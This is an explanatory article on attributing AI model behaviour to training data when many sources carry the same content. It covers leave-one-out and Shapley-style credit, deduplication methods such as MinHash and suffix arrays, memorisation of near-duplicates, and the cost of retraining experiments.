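# Attributing AI model behaviour to training sources that carry the same content

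## What attribution measures and why shared content makes it hard

Training data attribution tries to connect a model's behaviour with the data the model learned from. An attribution method scores each piece of training data for its part in a behaviour, such as answering a question, repeating a falsehood or writing in a recognisable style. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the aim as apportioning credit and blame among training examples. The task is hardest when many sources carry the same content. If only one website carries a fact, a developer can remove the site from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it still produces the fact. If fifty sites carry it, removing any one of them will probably change nothing, even though the model could not have learned the fact without at least one of them.

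### From training examples to behaviour

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), as HHR Art Law (2025) quotes it, describes machine learning as creating a statistical model from examples of inputs and expected outputs. Those examples are the training data. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the expected output is the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word.

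A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large collection of numbers that start at more or less arbitrary values. At each step of training, a program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is

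θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η ∇L(θ(t−1)),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

Every training batch adjusts the same parameters, so nobody can tell from the finished model which document changed which parameter. Each step also starts from where the previous one ended. If the model has already learned a fact from one page, its loss on a second page with the same fact is low, and the second page usually changes little. Without the first page, the model would have learned the fact from the second. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) points out that the earlier of two similar examples may reduce the loss more simply because it came first. Two training runs can therefore learn similar behaviour from different examples, as *From Behavior to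 Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) notes.

A source is a person, publisher, site or dataset that supplied training material. A unit is the piece of training data that an attribution method scores or removes as a whole. Sources and units need not match. A newspaper is one source, but its archive could count as one unit or as a hundred thousand, one for each article. If twelve papers print the same agency report, the twelve copies could form one unit with twelve sources. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, value either single examples or sets of examples, and apply their method both to individual patients' records and to whole health centres. The size of the training data also constrains the choice of unit. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of one openly documented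 language model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

"Behaviour" needs pinning down too. It may be the probability of one particular answer, the loss on one question or the accuracy over a whole test. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that the influence of a training example has no definite value until someone fixes the behaviour, the change to the data (deleting the example, say, or giving it more weight) and the training process that follows the change. Influence is then the expected difference

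B(changed model) − B(actual model),

where B is the chosen measure of behaviour and the expectation averages over the randomness of training. Two methods that fix these things differently can rank the same examples differently even when both calculations are exact. The bare statement that a source "influenced the model" is thus incomplete.

### Dependence, share and origin

Someone who asks where a model's behaviour came from may want to know whether the behaviour would change without a given source (dependence), how much of the credit belongs to that source (share), or where the content first came from (origin). These questions tend to have similar answers when every source contributes something different, which is probably why people treat them as one question, but the answers diverge when sources carry the same content.

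A model's behaviour depends on a source if the model would have behaved differently had it been trained without that source. Some proposals for giving credit rely entirely on this comparison. One is *counterfactual credit attribution*, a formal rule that *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) takes from earlier work by Livni and colleagues. It lets a system leave a document uncredited if the system's outputs are distributed almost as they would have been with that document excluded. The rule is sensible for an irrelevant document, but when two documents carry the same content, each can meet the condition because of the other, and both may go without credit.

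Asking what share of a model's performance each source contributed assumes a total that can be divided among the sources. The question has an answer even when no single source was necessary, because the performance came from somewhere and the shares ought to add up to the whole. Removing a source and observing the result is not enough to determine the shares. Dividing the total requires a rule, and the best-known candidates, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, average what a source adds to many different combinations of the others.

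The evidence for a piece of data's origin is its provenance, the record of where it came from and what it was copied or derived from. Text matching can supply part of that evidence. Liu and colleagues' OLMoTrace system finds stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data. They warn that the documents it retrieves should not be read as having caused the response. A match also doesn't identify the first author. The system retrieves at most ten snippets for each matching phrase and samples at random when there are more, so the original publication of a much-copied sentence may not appear.

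*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) separates *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support an output, whether or not they were in the training data, from *contributive* attribution, which finds training sources that influenced the output. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) adds a criterion based on use, under which a developer acknowledges a dataset because it went into the model, even if it affected no output. This may satisfy a contributor who wants acknowledgement, but it doesn't establish whether the model's behaviour depends on the dataset or what share of that behaviour to attribute to it.

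How much credit a source receives, where its content came from and how much a model depends on it are separate questions. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) gives the case of a data packager who duplicates a dataset and adds nothing to it. A rule that gives identical data identical credit splits the value evenly between the packager and the copyright holders, even though all the content came from the copyright holders. Knowing where data came from also doesn't show how much a model depends on it. Bouadi and colleagues, who work with artificial training tasks whose full history they know, point out that two tasks with identical provenance may have very different effects on training.

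### Forms of redundancy

Redundancy means that more than one unit contains the same useful content. It takes several forms, which differ in how much wording the units share.

- An exact copy repeats the text without any change, as when several sites publish the same press release.
- A near-duplicate differs in small ways, such as a few changed words. In software, a programmer may copy a function and rename its variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains why this defeats exact matching: each new name breaks the match, and what remains is a set of short fragments that many other files also contain.
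- A paraphrase expresses the same content in different words, so that a search for common phrases may find nothing.
- An independently reported fact reaches two units by separate routes. Two journalists attend the same hearing and both report the verdict.
- A common style need not involve any common statement. Thousands of scientific papers follow the same order and use the same stock phrases, and a model can pick up the manner from almost any large selection of them.

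The text does not always show why documents share content. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and their system finds the same wording in several training documents. Some of those pages may have copied from others, or their writers may have separately chosen the ordinary way to state the fact, and the match alone is not enough to tell which happened. Documents that share a style may have no wording in common to match. Wührl and colleagues observe that string matching may be enough to attribute some facts but not the stylistic features of creative writing.

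The difference between a copy and an independent report matters little when asking whether a model's behaviour depends on a particular source, since either can supply the fact if the other is removed. It matters much more when asking where the content originated, because a copy derives from an earlier text and an independent report does not.

### Four sources and a missing 60 points

Let N be the set of all units and S any subset of N. The utility V(S) measures the value of a model trained on S, for example by its accuracy or revenue. Three other quantities are defined in terms of V.

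The marginal contribution of unit i to a selection S that does not contain it is the change in utility from adding it, V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S).

The leave-one-out effect of i is the utility lost when a developer removes i alone and trains again: V(N) − V(N − {i}).

The group effect of a set of units G is the utility lost by removing all of G together, V(N) − V(N − G).

Suppose there are four sources, each a single unit. A, B and C carry the same fact, and D carries a fact that appears nowhere else. A model gains a utility of 60 if its training data include at least one of A, B and C, and 40 if they include D. With all four the utility is 100, and with none it is 0.

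| Sources removed | Utility of the retrained model | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 40 |
| A and B | 100 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 60 |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 100 |

The leave-one-out effects of A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 0 and 40. They add up to 40, although the model is worth 100, and the missing 60 is the group effect of A, B and C. The ranking is also misleading, because D comes first even though the fact that A, B and C carry is worth 60 and D's is worth 40. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same inversion on a larger scale, where a hundred examples of something common and essential can all rank below one example of something less important but unique.

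The zero for A is correct, because utility would not fall if A alone were missing. The leave-one-out effect is a source's marginal contribution to the selection that already contains every other source, which is where a redundant source adds least. A could join eight selections of the other three sources. It adds 60 to the empty selection and to D alone, and nothing to the six that include B or C. D adds 40 to every selection it could join, so a single removal measures its contribution well.

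Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, analyse a model with the same structure. Eight training points fall into clusters of three, two, two and one, and each cluster is useful if at least one of its points is present. Only the point alone in its cluster has a leave-one-out effect above zero. K and Søgaard had earlier described a pair of points that together hold a classifier's boundary in place. Removing either point hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely, so they argue that it is misleading to call the points uninfluential based on the single removals. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, explain that leaving an example out removes only the information unique to it, not the information also present in other examples.

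D together with any one of A, B or C is sufficient for the full utility of 100, but only D is necessary. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that most influence methods are used to find necessary examples, those whose removal would reduce performance even with much of the other data still in place. If three examples carry the same fact, such a method would pick out none of them. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce an outcome.

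The example is more extreme than most real data, because the first copy supplies the whole 60 and later copies add nothing. In practice, a second encounter with a fact often still helps a model. Guu and colleagues illustrate partial overlap with two examples that each cut the loss in half. Training on one brings the loss from 100 to 50, and training on both brings it to 25. Leaving out either example therefore raises the final loss by 25, but leaving out both raises it by 75, more than the two separate effects combined. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this is the usual pattern for groups of related examples. The sum of the separate effects can also be too high. If a model needs two sources together to learn something worth 60, removing either one loses the full 60, so the leave-one-out effects add up to 120. Telling whether the sum is too low or too high requires knowing how the sources interact.

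### Who needs the answer

Developers tracing a fault are concerned mainly with dependence. Suppose the fact in A, B and C is false and the model repeats it. Deleting A alone will not repair the model, and a developer who takes A's score of zero to mean that A is free of the error will look in the wrong place. Worledge and colleagues add that influence scores may flag material unrelated to the content of the output, so a developer looking for misinformation also has to check which of the flagged sources contain it.

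A person who refuses to let their work be used may want it removed from the training data, or may want the model to lose what it gained from the work. If that person is A, removing the work achieves only the first.

For people claiming payment, the main question is share, but origin also matters when one claimant has copied from another. Ghorbani and Zou start from the idea that patients whose records train a medical model should receive fair compensation. Wührl and colleagues contrast a novelist who would accept training in return for payment with an academic who would settle for citations. If a developer paid by leave-one-out effect, at one unit of money per point of utility, D would receive 40 and A, B and C would receive nothing. The developer would keep the 60 points made possible by their shared fact without paying for them.

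## Finding which sources carry the same content and choosing the units to score

In the four-source example, the missing 60 points appeared only when the developer removed A, B and C together. Real documents are not labelled by the facts they share, so someone has to search for shared content before scoring anything. Most of the search tools come from deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data, which developers do mainly to save computation and reduce memorisation. Attribution requires the list of matching documents, but many deduplication programs discard it along with the extra copies.

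### Exact copies

The test that takes the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts get identical codes, so a program can find every exact copy in a corpus by sorting the codes. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes this step for an archive of German academic websites, where it reduced 786 million documents to 111 million distinct texts.

Changing even one byte of a text changes its hash, so matching hashes misses copies with trivial differences. In a web corpus that *CMASS* (2026) examines, two of the twenty largest groups of exact duplicates have the same visible text and differ by one whitespace byte. *CORTEX* (2026) avoids this by standardising spaces, line breaks and invisible characters before hashing. Heavier standardisation catches more copies but can also merge texts that differ in substance. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware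 Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces dates, prices and other numbers with a placeholder before hashing each line or sentence. This groups web templates that differ only in a date, as intended, but it would also group "The fire in the warehouse killed 12 people" with the same sentence reporting 21 deaths.

A suffix array can find a passage shared by two otherwise different documents, which hashing whole documents would miss. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses the example of "banana", whose suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes that begin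 alike next to each other. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", which shows that "ana" occurs twice in the word. To search a corpus, a program joins all the documents into one sequence and looks for neighbouring suffixes that share a long opening.

A single array for a web-scale corpus takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually split the corpus into shards and search each one separately. Wang and colleagues point out that this never compares copies in different shards. If C copies of a passage are assigned at random to N shards, the chance that a given copy has no other copy in its shard is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, reports using 57 shards. With random assignment, a search like this would miss a passage with only two copies 98% of the time, but would almost never miss one with a thousand. Missing pairs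 is acceptable when cleaning a corpus, but it matters for attribution because a second copy is enough to reduce a source's leave-one-out effect to zero.

### Near-duplicates and the choice of threshold

To find near-duplicates, a program cuts each document into overlapping runs of words or characters, known as shingles, and counts how many two documents share. Take two sentences:

- The council approved the new bridge on Monday.
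- The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday.

Each sentence has six three-word shingles, and the two sentences share five. The Jaccard similarity J is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles across both texts, here 5/7, or about 0.71. Changing a word in the middle of the sentence lowers the similarity more because that word belongs to three shingles. Replacing "new" with "old" in the first sentence leaves three shared shingles out of nine, a similarity of 0.33 with the original.

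No program can compare every pair among billions of documents, so developers use MinHash, a way of estimating J from short signatures. The program applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Two documents have the same smallest value with probability J, because the smallest value in the combined set is equally likely to come from any of the distinct shingles, and the documents agree only if it comes from a shared one. Many hash functions together give each document a signature. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes a corpus of Armenian web news, uses 112 of them in 14 bands of 8. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on at least one whole band, which happens with probability

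1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

That is about 5% at J = 0.5, 63% for the two council sentences and 92% at J = 0.8.

The developer also sets a threshold for accepting a pair. At 0.7 the council sentences count as duplicates and at 0.8 they do not. Programs then commonly link the accepted pairs into clusters, as *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes for a multilingual corpus. If one document matches a second and the second matches a third, all three join the same cluster, even if the similarity between the first and third is below the threshold. *K2-V2* (2025) reports clusters made up of successive versions of one page, such as a staff list that someone edits over the years. The earliest and latest versions might have few names in common. Lowering the threshold can therefore merge two large clusters through a single new link.

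*From Zero to Hero* tests how much such details matter by running a second deduplication tool with nearly the same settings on a sample of 100,000 documents. The two tools agreed on whether to remove a document in 99.2% of cases, but the second reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's clusters exactly. The paper reasonably concludes that the tools are equivalent except near the threshold. For scoring clusters, the 71.9% matters more, because a cluster's membership determines which sources can be credited with its score.

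Lowering the similarity threshold is a poor way to detect that one document contains another. If a page of 5,000 distinct shingles quotes an article of 500 in full, their Jaccard similarity is 0.1. Containment, the fraction of the shorter text's shingles that also appear in the longer one, is 1. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of historical Polish, applied a containment test after deduplication and found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents had at least half their content in the training portion. It also describes a case that both measures miss, in which a clean transcription of a book and a machine-read scan of an edition in old spelling share too little exact wording for shingles to match them.

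### Searching for paraphrases

An embedding model converts a document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then search for each document's nearest neighbours, including paraphrases and translations that share no wording with it. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, did this for 192 million educational web documents that had already been deduplicated. In samples of up to about a million documents, the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrank slowly and predictably as the sample grew, but beyond ten million it shrank much faster. A very large corpus can therefore contain many documents that are close in meaning even after textual duplicates are removed.

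Two documents can be close in meaning without sharing a fact. An embedding summarises a whole document, so reports of two different football matches may lie closer together than a report of one match and a long biography that mentions its score. There is also no obvious place to set the similarity threshold.

Kazdan and colleagues propose judging duplicates by their effect on training instead. Two documents are *effective duplicates* for a given model if their gradients point in nearly the same direction. In a test with 1,000 documents, weaker models' gradients for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, the gradients for translations were consistently closer. A grouping of sources made for a small model may therefore not suit a larger one trained on the same data, because sources may be redundant for one model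 but not the other.

### How redundant real corpora are

Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, repeats an older estimate that 3–14% of the tokens in web datasets appear nearly identically in several documents. Recent pipelines that combine many crawls remove far more. The web data for *Olmo 3* came from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that revisits sites repeatedly. Initial filtering left 38.7 billion documents. Exact hashing removed 67% of them, MinHash removed 23% of the remainder, and a search for repeated substrings cut another 14% of the text, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Wang and colleagues used document-level MinHash to reduce another web corpus from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, but lines that occurred only once still made up only 54% of the remaining text. *FLUX* (2026) reports that near-duplicates accounted for about 34% of the content in just two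 filtered snapshots from late 2025.

Much of this repetition comes from crawling the same page many times, which adds documents but not sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles in which the English part falls from 79 million articles to 21 million when each web address is counted once. Other repetition crosses sources. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports that 96.2% of the clusters of duplicate paragraphs in a large book collection span more than one volume, and that 56.8% of the books contain at least one such paragraph. Duplication rates also vary with publishing culture. The procedure that removed 22.4% of documents from the Armenian news corpus removed only 0.9% from a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler.

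The measured share of duplicated text depends on the detection method. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that, in the web portion of a multilingual corpus, a near-duplicate search flagged about 0.7% of documents, while a substring search aimed at the longer documents found that 21.67% of the data, by bytes, was duplicated.

Machine-generated corpora can be even more repetitive. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) examines the output of a pipeline in which language models extracted diagnoses, relations and question-answer pairs from 167,034 published patient narratives. Counting tokens as strings separated by spaces, the raw training corpus was about 8.5 times as large as its deduplicated version. Counting a language model's own tokens, the full output was 2.51 billion tokens long, and 10.9% of it was unique content. Copies of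 the patient narratives, which the pipeline attached to each extracted item, made up 67.5%, repeated model-written text made up 11.9%, and the rest was identifiers and other structure.

Near-duplicate matching lowered the share of unique strings in a sample of the generated text only from 57.8% to 56.3%, so most of the repetition was verbatim. Lazem and Teahan then trained a clinical language model on each version of the text, using equal numbers of tokens. The model trained on deduplicated text scored 0.701 on a disease-recognition test, against 0.672 for the one trained on raw text. Repeated tokens helped the model less than new ones, as the earlier account of partial overlap would suggest.

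### What inexact copies add to memorisation

Standard deduplication is based on the assumption that the copies it leaves behind matter little. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and further trained four existing models on a random selection of them, together with altered versions. They measured how well an observer could tell from a model's predictions which passages it had been trained on. They also repeated the experiment with exact copies only, so they could express each altered version's contribution as a fraction of an exact copy's.

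| Altered version | Worth, as a fraction of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Two copies of a passage, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, add more to memorisation than one exact copy. Shilov and colleagues call this *mosaic memory*, because the model memorises a passage by assembling fragments from similar passages. Paraphrases added more to memorisation when they kept more of the original wording, which suggests that the models were mainly memorising words rather than meaning.

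This result need not conflict with what Kazdan and colleagues found for translations, because Shilov and colleagues measured memorisation of a particular passage, while Kazdan and colleagues measured the similarity of whole training updates. Shilov and colleagues also used small models and note that larger ones may behave differently. Which sources to group together depends on the behaviour in question. Near-duplicates are the obvious choice when a model recites a passage, but paraphrases may matter as much when it states a fact.

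Inexact copies can survive deduplication because searches that compare whole documents miss passages repeated in otherwise different documents, and searches for repeated passages usually look for an unbroken run of about 50 tokens. Two well-placed changes to a 100-token passage are enough to leave no run that long. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a web corpus already deduplicated by document. Each sequence had an average of about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits. Applying the 50-token rule as well would still have left an average of 2,500 versions within 20 edits. A developer who removes every exact copy of a text therefore cannot assume that the model will be unable to complete it. These figures describe passages repeated unusually often, and the researchers extrapolated them from a scan of 5% of the corpus.

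One example is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes. The articles follow a template and differ in the name and a few details. Grouping them makes sense when tracing where a model learned the template, but would be a mistake when tracing where it learned the location of one commune, since only one of the articles may give it.

### From groups to units

The document is the easiest unit to remove, but when the training data contains several editions of one novel, each might score zero because the others remain after it is removed. Treating the work as the unit solves this, although connecting editions that text matching has missed may require a library catalogue. The party with a claim is often an author or publisher, and scoring everything they supplied as one unit removes the redundancy within their own output. When twelve newspapers have printed the same agency report, however,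 the unit has to be the cluster of copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a pipeline for Portuguese web text that can keep every copy and label it with the identity and size of its cluster, which scoring by cluster requires.

The choice changes the results for A, B, C and D as follows.

| Units | Leave-one-out effects, in the same order | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 0; 0; 0; 40 | 40 |
| {A, B}; C; D | 0; 0; 40 | 40 |
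| {A, B, C}; D | 60; 40 | 100 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 100 | 100 |

Scoring {A, B, C} as one unit recovers the missing 60 and ranks the fact they share above D's, but the measurement no longer distinguishes A from B or C. It is equally consistent with giving each of them 20 or giving A all 60.

The second row shows why an incomplete search is so damaging. If C is a paraphrase that MinHash missed, removing {A, B} has no effect, so finding two of the three copies is no better than finding none. Including too many documents is a less noticeable error. Suppose a loose threshold adds a fifth document, E, which is on the same topic but contributes nothing. The cluster's effect is still 60, and E appears to contribute to it.

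Overlaps also link sources indirectly. *Dataset Collections* (2026) traces shared images among public collections of medical scans and finds 107 datasets linked, directly or through others, in a single group. Yet removing all duplicate copies shrinks the combined data by only 7.2%, so a unit that joined every overlapping dataset would contain mostly material that its members do not share. Clusters of individual scans, or of passages in text, avoid this problem, but removing a cluster means cutting pieces out of many datasets or documents.

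*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests on a small scale what happens when the same fact appears in several places, using documents given to a model as input rather than training data. Long reports often repeat a figure in a chart, a sentence and a summary, while a benchmark labels only one of these places as the evidence. The study tested four models on questions about such repeated facts, with 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model. Masking only the labelled passage left 76–94% of these answers correct, while masking every known copy left 20–53% correct. For 41–56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, the dependence on the repeated fact showed up only when all the known copies were masked. With so few questions the estimates are rough, but the lower end of every 95% interval was above 22 percentage points. Random masks of the same area changed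 far fewer answers.

Finding the copies automatically was difficult even within single documents. Searching for the key number or phrase found 88% of the pages with copies, but three quarters of the pages it returned contained no copy, because a figure such as "41%" recurs with unrelated meanings. Asking a model to verify each candidate made the results more precise but found only about half of the pages with copies. Yuan and colleagues stress that even masking every copy does not identify which one the model read.

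### Who copied whom

Similarity also cannot show which source copied the other, because measures such as Jaccard similarity and embedding distance give the same value in either order. The length of a shared passage gives some indication of whether anyone copied at all. Wang and colleagues observe that short identical passages can arise independently, while long ones more often come from templates or copying. A shared misprint or invented detail is stronger evidence of copying, but it doesn't show who copied whom either.

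Establishing which source copied the other requires records from outside the text. A publication timestamp or an edit history can show that one version existed before another. A registration shows that someone held a text by a certain date, though not that they wrote it. Crawl logs show when a crawler collected a page, but the crawler may well have reached a popular copy before the obscure original. *RefinedGAW* keeps the web addresses, timestamps and capture history of each text after merging its copies, so an investigator can at least see where the text appeared and when the crawler found it. The direction of copying is easiest to establish in the clinical pipeline, because Lazem and Teahan knew which fields it filled by copying. Some payment rules rely on such records to favour originals over copies.

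Ordinary deduplication can destroy evidence of which source is the original. In each cluster of near-duplicates, *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that chooses by configured source priorities and document quality, and *CORTEX* keeps the copy that comes first in file order. None of these rules is designed to select the original. If such a rule keeps B and deletes A and C before training, B's leave-one-out effect is 60. That score is correct for that training run, but it doesn't show whether B wrote the text or copied it from A.

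Even complete records cannot establish that two reports were written independently. If two journalists attend the same hearing and publish an hour apart, the timestamps show only who published first. There will be no log of copying if neither copied, but there may also be none if the second journalist read the first report and rewrote it.

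## Removing a source and retraining the model

The four-source example assumed that the utility of every retrained model was known. With a real model, an investigator has to measure each utility, which takes at least one training run and usually many.

### Leave-one-out retraining and its noise

The investigator first trains a model on all the data and measures the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a test question. They then delete one unit, train a new model from scratch with the same settings and measure the same behaviour. The difference between the two measurements estimates the unit's leave-one-out effect. Testing N units this way takes N + 1 training runs.

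Comparing one training run with the source and one without it is rarely enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data give different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each run as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts that distribution, so the difference between a single run with the example and a single run without it may be almost entirely due to chance.

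A rough calculation shows how many runs this averaging requires. Suppose the loss on a question varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and removing a certain page raises the average loss by a tenth of σ. With R independent runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). Reducing the standard error to half the size of the effect takes 800 runs with the page and 800 without it. Some earlier researchers had concluded that estimates of influence that take little compute cannot predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that a low correlation is expected when the retraining results are so noisy.

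Using the same random choices in both runs removes part of the noise. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, did this to check a cheap estimate of their own, using 1,024 text passages and GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They picked 50 passages at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one of the chosen passages missing. Runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and used the same batches, except that the batch with the missing passage contained seven passages instead of eight. The measured effect of passage i on a test text q was

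Δ(q, i) = (1/50) Σₛ [ℓ(q; without i, seed s) − ℓ(q; all passages, seed s)],

where ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over the seeds.

This took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs and covered fewer than 5% of the passages. Covering all 1,024 would have taken 51,250 runs, and covering the 232,585 passages in the full collection would have taken more than 11 million. The two low-compute estimates that Li and colleagues tested had average rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 with the measured effects. These estimates are informative but cannot replace retraining, although noise left in the measurements may partly explain why the correlations were not higher.

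Averaging across runs can hide a real effect. In a small regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

### Training on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each new model gives information about only one unit. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, instead trained many models on random subsets of the data. For any document, they could then compare the models that had seen it with those that had not. The same set of models serves for every document. In terms of loss, the influence of example i on example t is

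I(i → t) = E[ℓ(t) | i not in the training subset] − E[ℓ(t) | i in the training subset],

where each expectation averages over the other contents of the subset and over the randomness of training. A positive value means that training on i helps the model predict t. When i and t are the same example, the result is its self-influence, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual memorisation and measure by accuracy instead of loss.

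"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" describes an experiment that trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and left out of about 300. Leave-one-out retraining, which trains a separate model without each document, would have needed about 2.1 million models per collection, and more to average over random seeds.

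Using subsets also changes what the comparison measures. In the four-source example, suppose each model trains on a random half of the sources, so that each source is present with probability one half. A adds its 60 only in the quarter of these subsets that lack both B and C, so its average effect is 15, compared with a leave-one-out effect of 0. D's effect is 40 either way. (With random halves, this average is the Banzhaf value.) If each source is present with probability one quarter, A's average rises to about 34, because B and C are more often absent. Smaller subsets therefore make the effects of redundant sources easier to detect, but the measured effects are those in a model trained on much less data. With enough copies, the average effect falls close to zero again. If ten sources carried the fact, each would have an average effect of about 0.12 in random halves.

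Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real text. An unusual news report in all capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens 65 percentage points more accurately than models that had not seen it. Two stock-market notices written to the same template scored only 0.036 each. Documents with more near-duplicates generally scored lower. They designed the measure this way to separate the memorisation of isolated details from familiarity with common text. A low score is weak evidence of whether a model can reproduce a document.

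### Near-duplicates lower self-influence but make text easier to extract

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested the effect of near-duplicates directly. They built a dataset of 1,500 question-and-answer records. It contained 1,000 records that appeared once and 100 others that appeared in five versions each, the original and four copies, each with one random token of the answer replaced.

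They fine-tuned (trained further) an existing language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, 1,000 times, including each record in each run with probability one half, so about 500 models were trained on any given record and about 500 were not. From these models they calculated the influence of every record on every other, 2.25 million values. They repeated the calculation with smaller groups of models and found that the self-influence values, which measure each record's influence on itself, had become very stable by 500 models.

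Meeus and colleagues measured how easily someone could extract the text from a model trained on all 1,500 records. They gave the model each question and used BLEU, a score for overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1, to compare its answer with the recorded one.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU score of the extracted answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
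| Largest influence divided by second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The duplicated records had about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones, but their BLEU scores were five times as high. Anyone using self-influence to find text that a model might reproduce would have wrongly judged the duplicated records safer. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model repeated most of a duplicated answer word for word, including the two names that the fish's marketer had rejected, but it got the marketer's own name and the date wrong.

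The size of the drop also gives some idea of how much the versions overlap. The other four versions of a record are all missing from one sixteenth of the random subsets. If the model learned everything from the first version it saw, self-influence should have fallen to roughly a sixteenth of its value for unique records, or about 0.09. The measured 0.495 suggests that a second or third version still helped considerably. The comparison is rough, because the two groups contain different records and a model may learn more in total from a record that appears five times in its training data.

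Meeus and colleagues propose the ratio in the last row, which they call the *Top-1 Influence Margin*, for recognising such cases. Normally, training on a record helps a model predict that record far more than training on any other record does, so the largest influence is much larger than the second. A ratio close to 1 means some other record helps almost as much, which is a sign that self-influence understates memorisation. The list of influences also shows which records to group. For one duplicated record they examined, the five largest influences came from its five versions.

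The researchers tested the ratio on real data by training 1,000 image classifiers on random halves of 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For the image with the lowest ratio, self-influence was 0.6680 and the influence of another image was 0.6681. The two images were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs with the five next-lowest ratios. The researchers considered only images with above-median self-influence, because the ratio can also be near 1 when no image has much influence. A high ratio is weaker evidence that no other source carries the same content, since several paraphrases could each have a moderate influence well below the largest.

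### Removing a source without retraining

The losses in these experiments are averages over many models, but the question of whose work went into a particular picture concerns one output of one model. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this question for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, starting from random noise. They avoided retraining by building models from which they could remove any unit after training.

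Their *diffusion ensemble* consists of several diffusion models, each trained separately on part of the data. At every step of generating an image, the ensemble averages its components' predictions. To remove a unit, the researchers switch off every component trained on it and average the predictions of the rest. They call this *ablation*. The remaining components were not trained on the unit, so nothing in their parameters can come from it.

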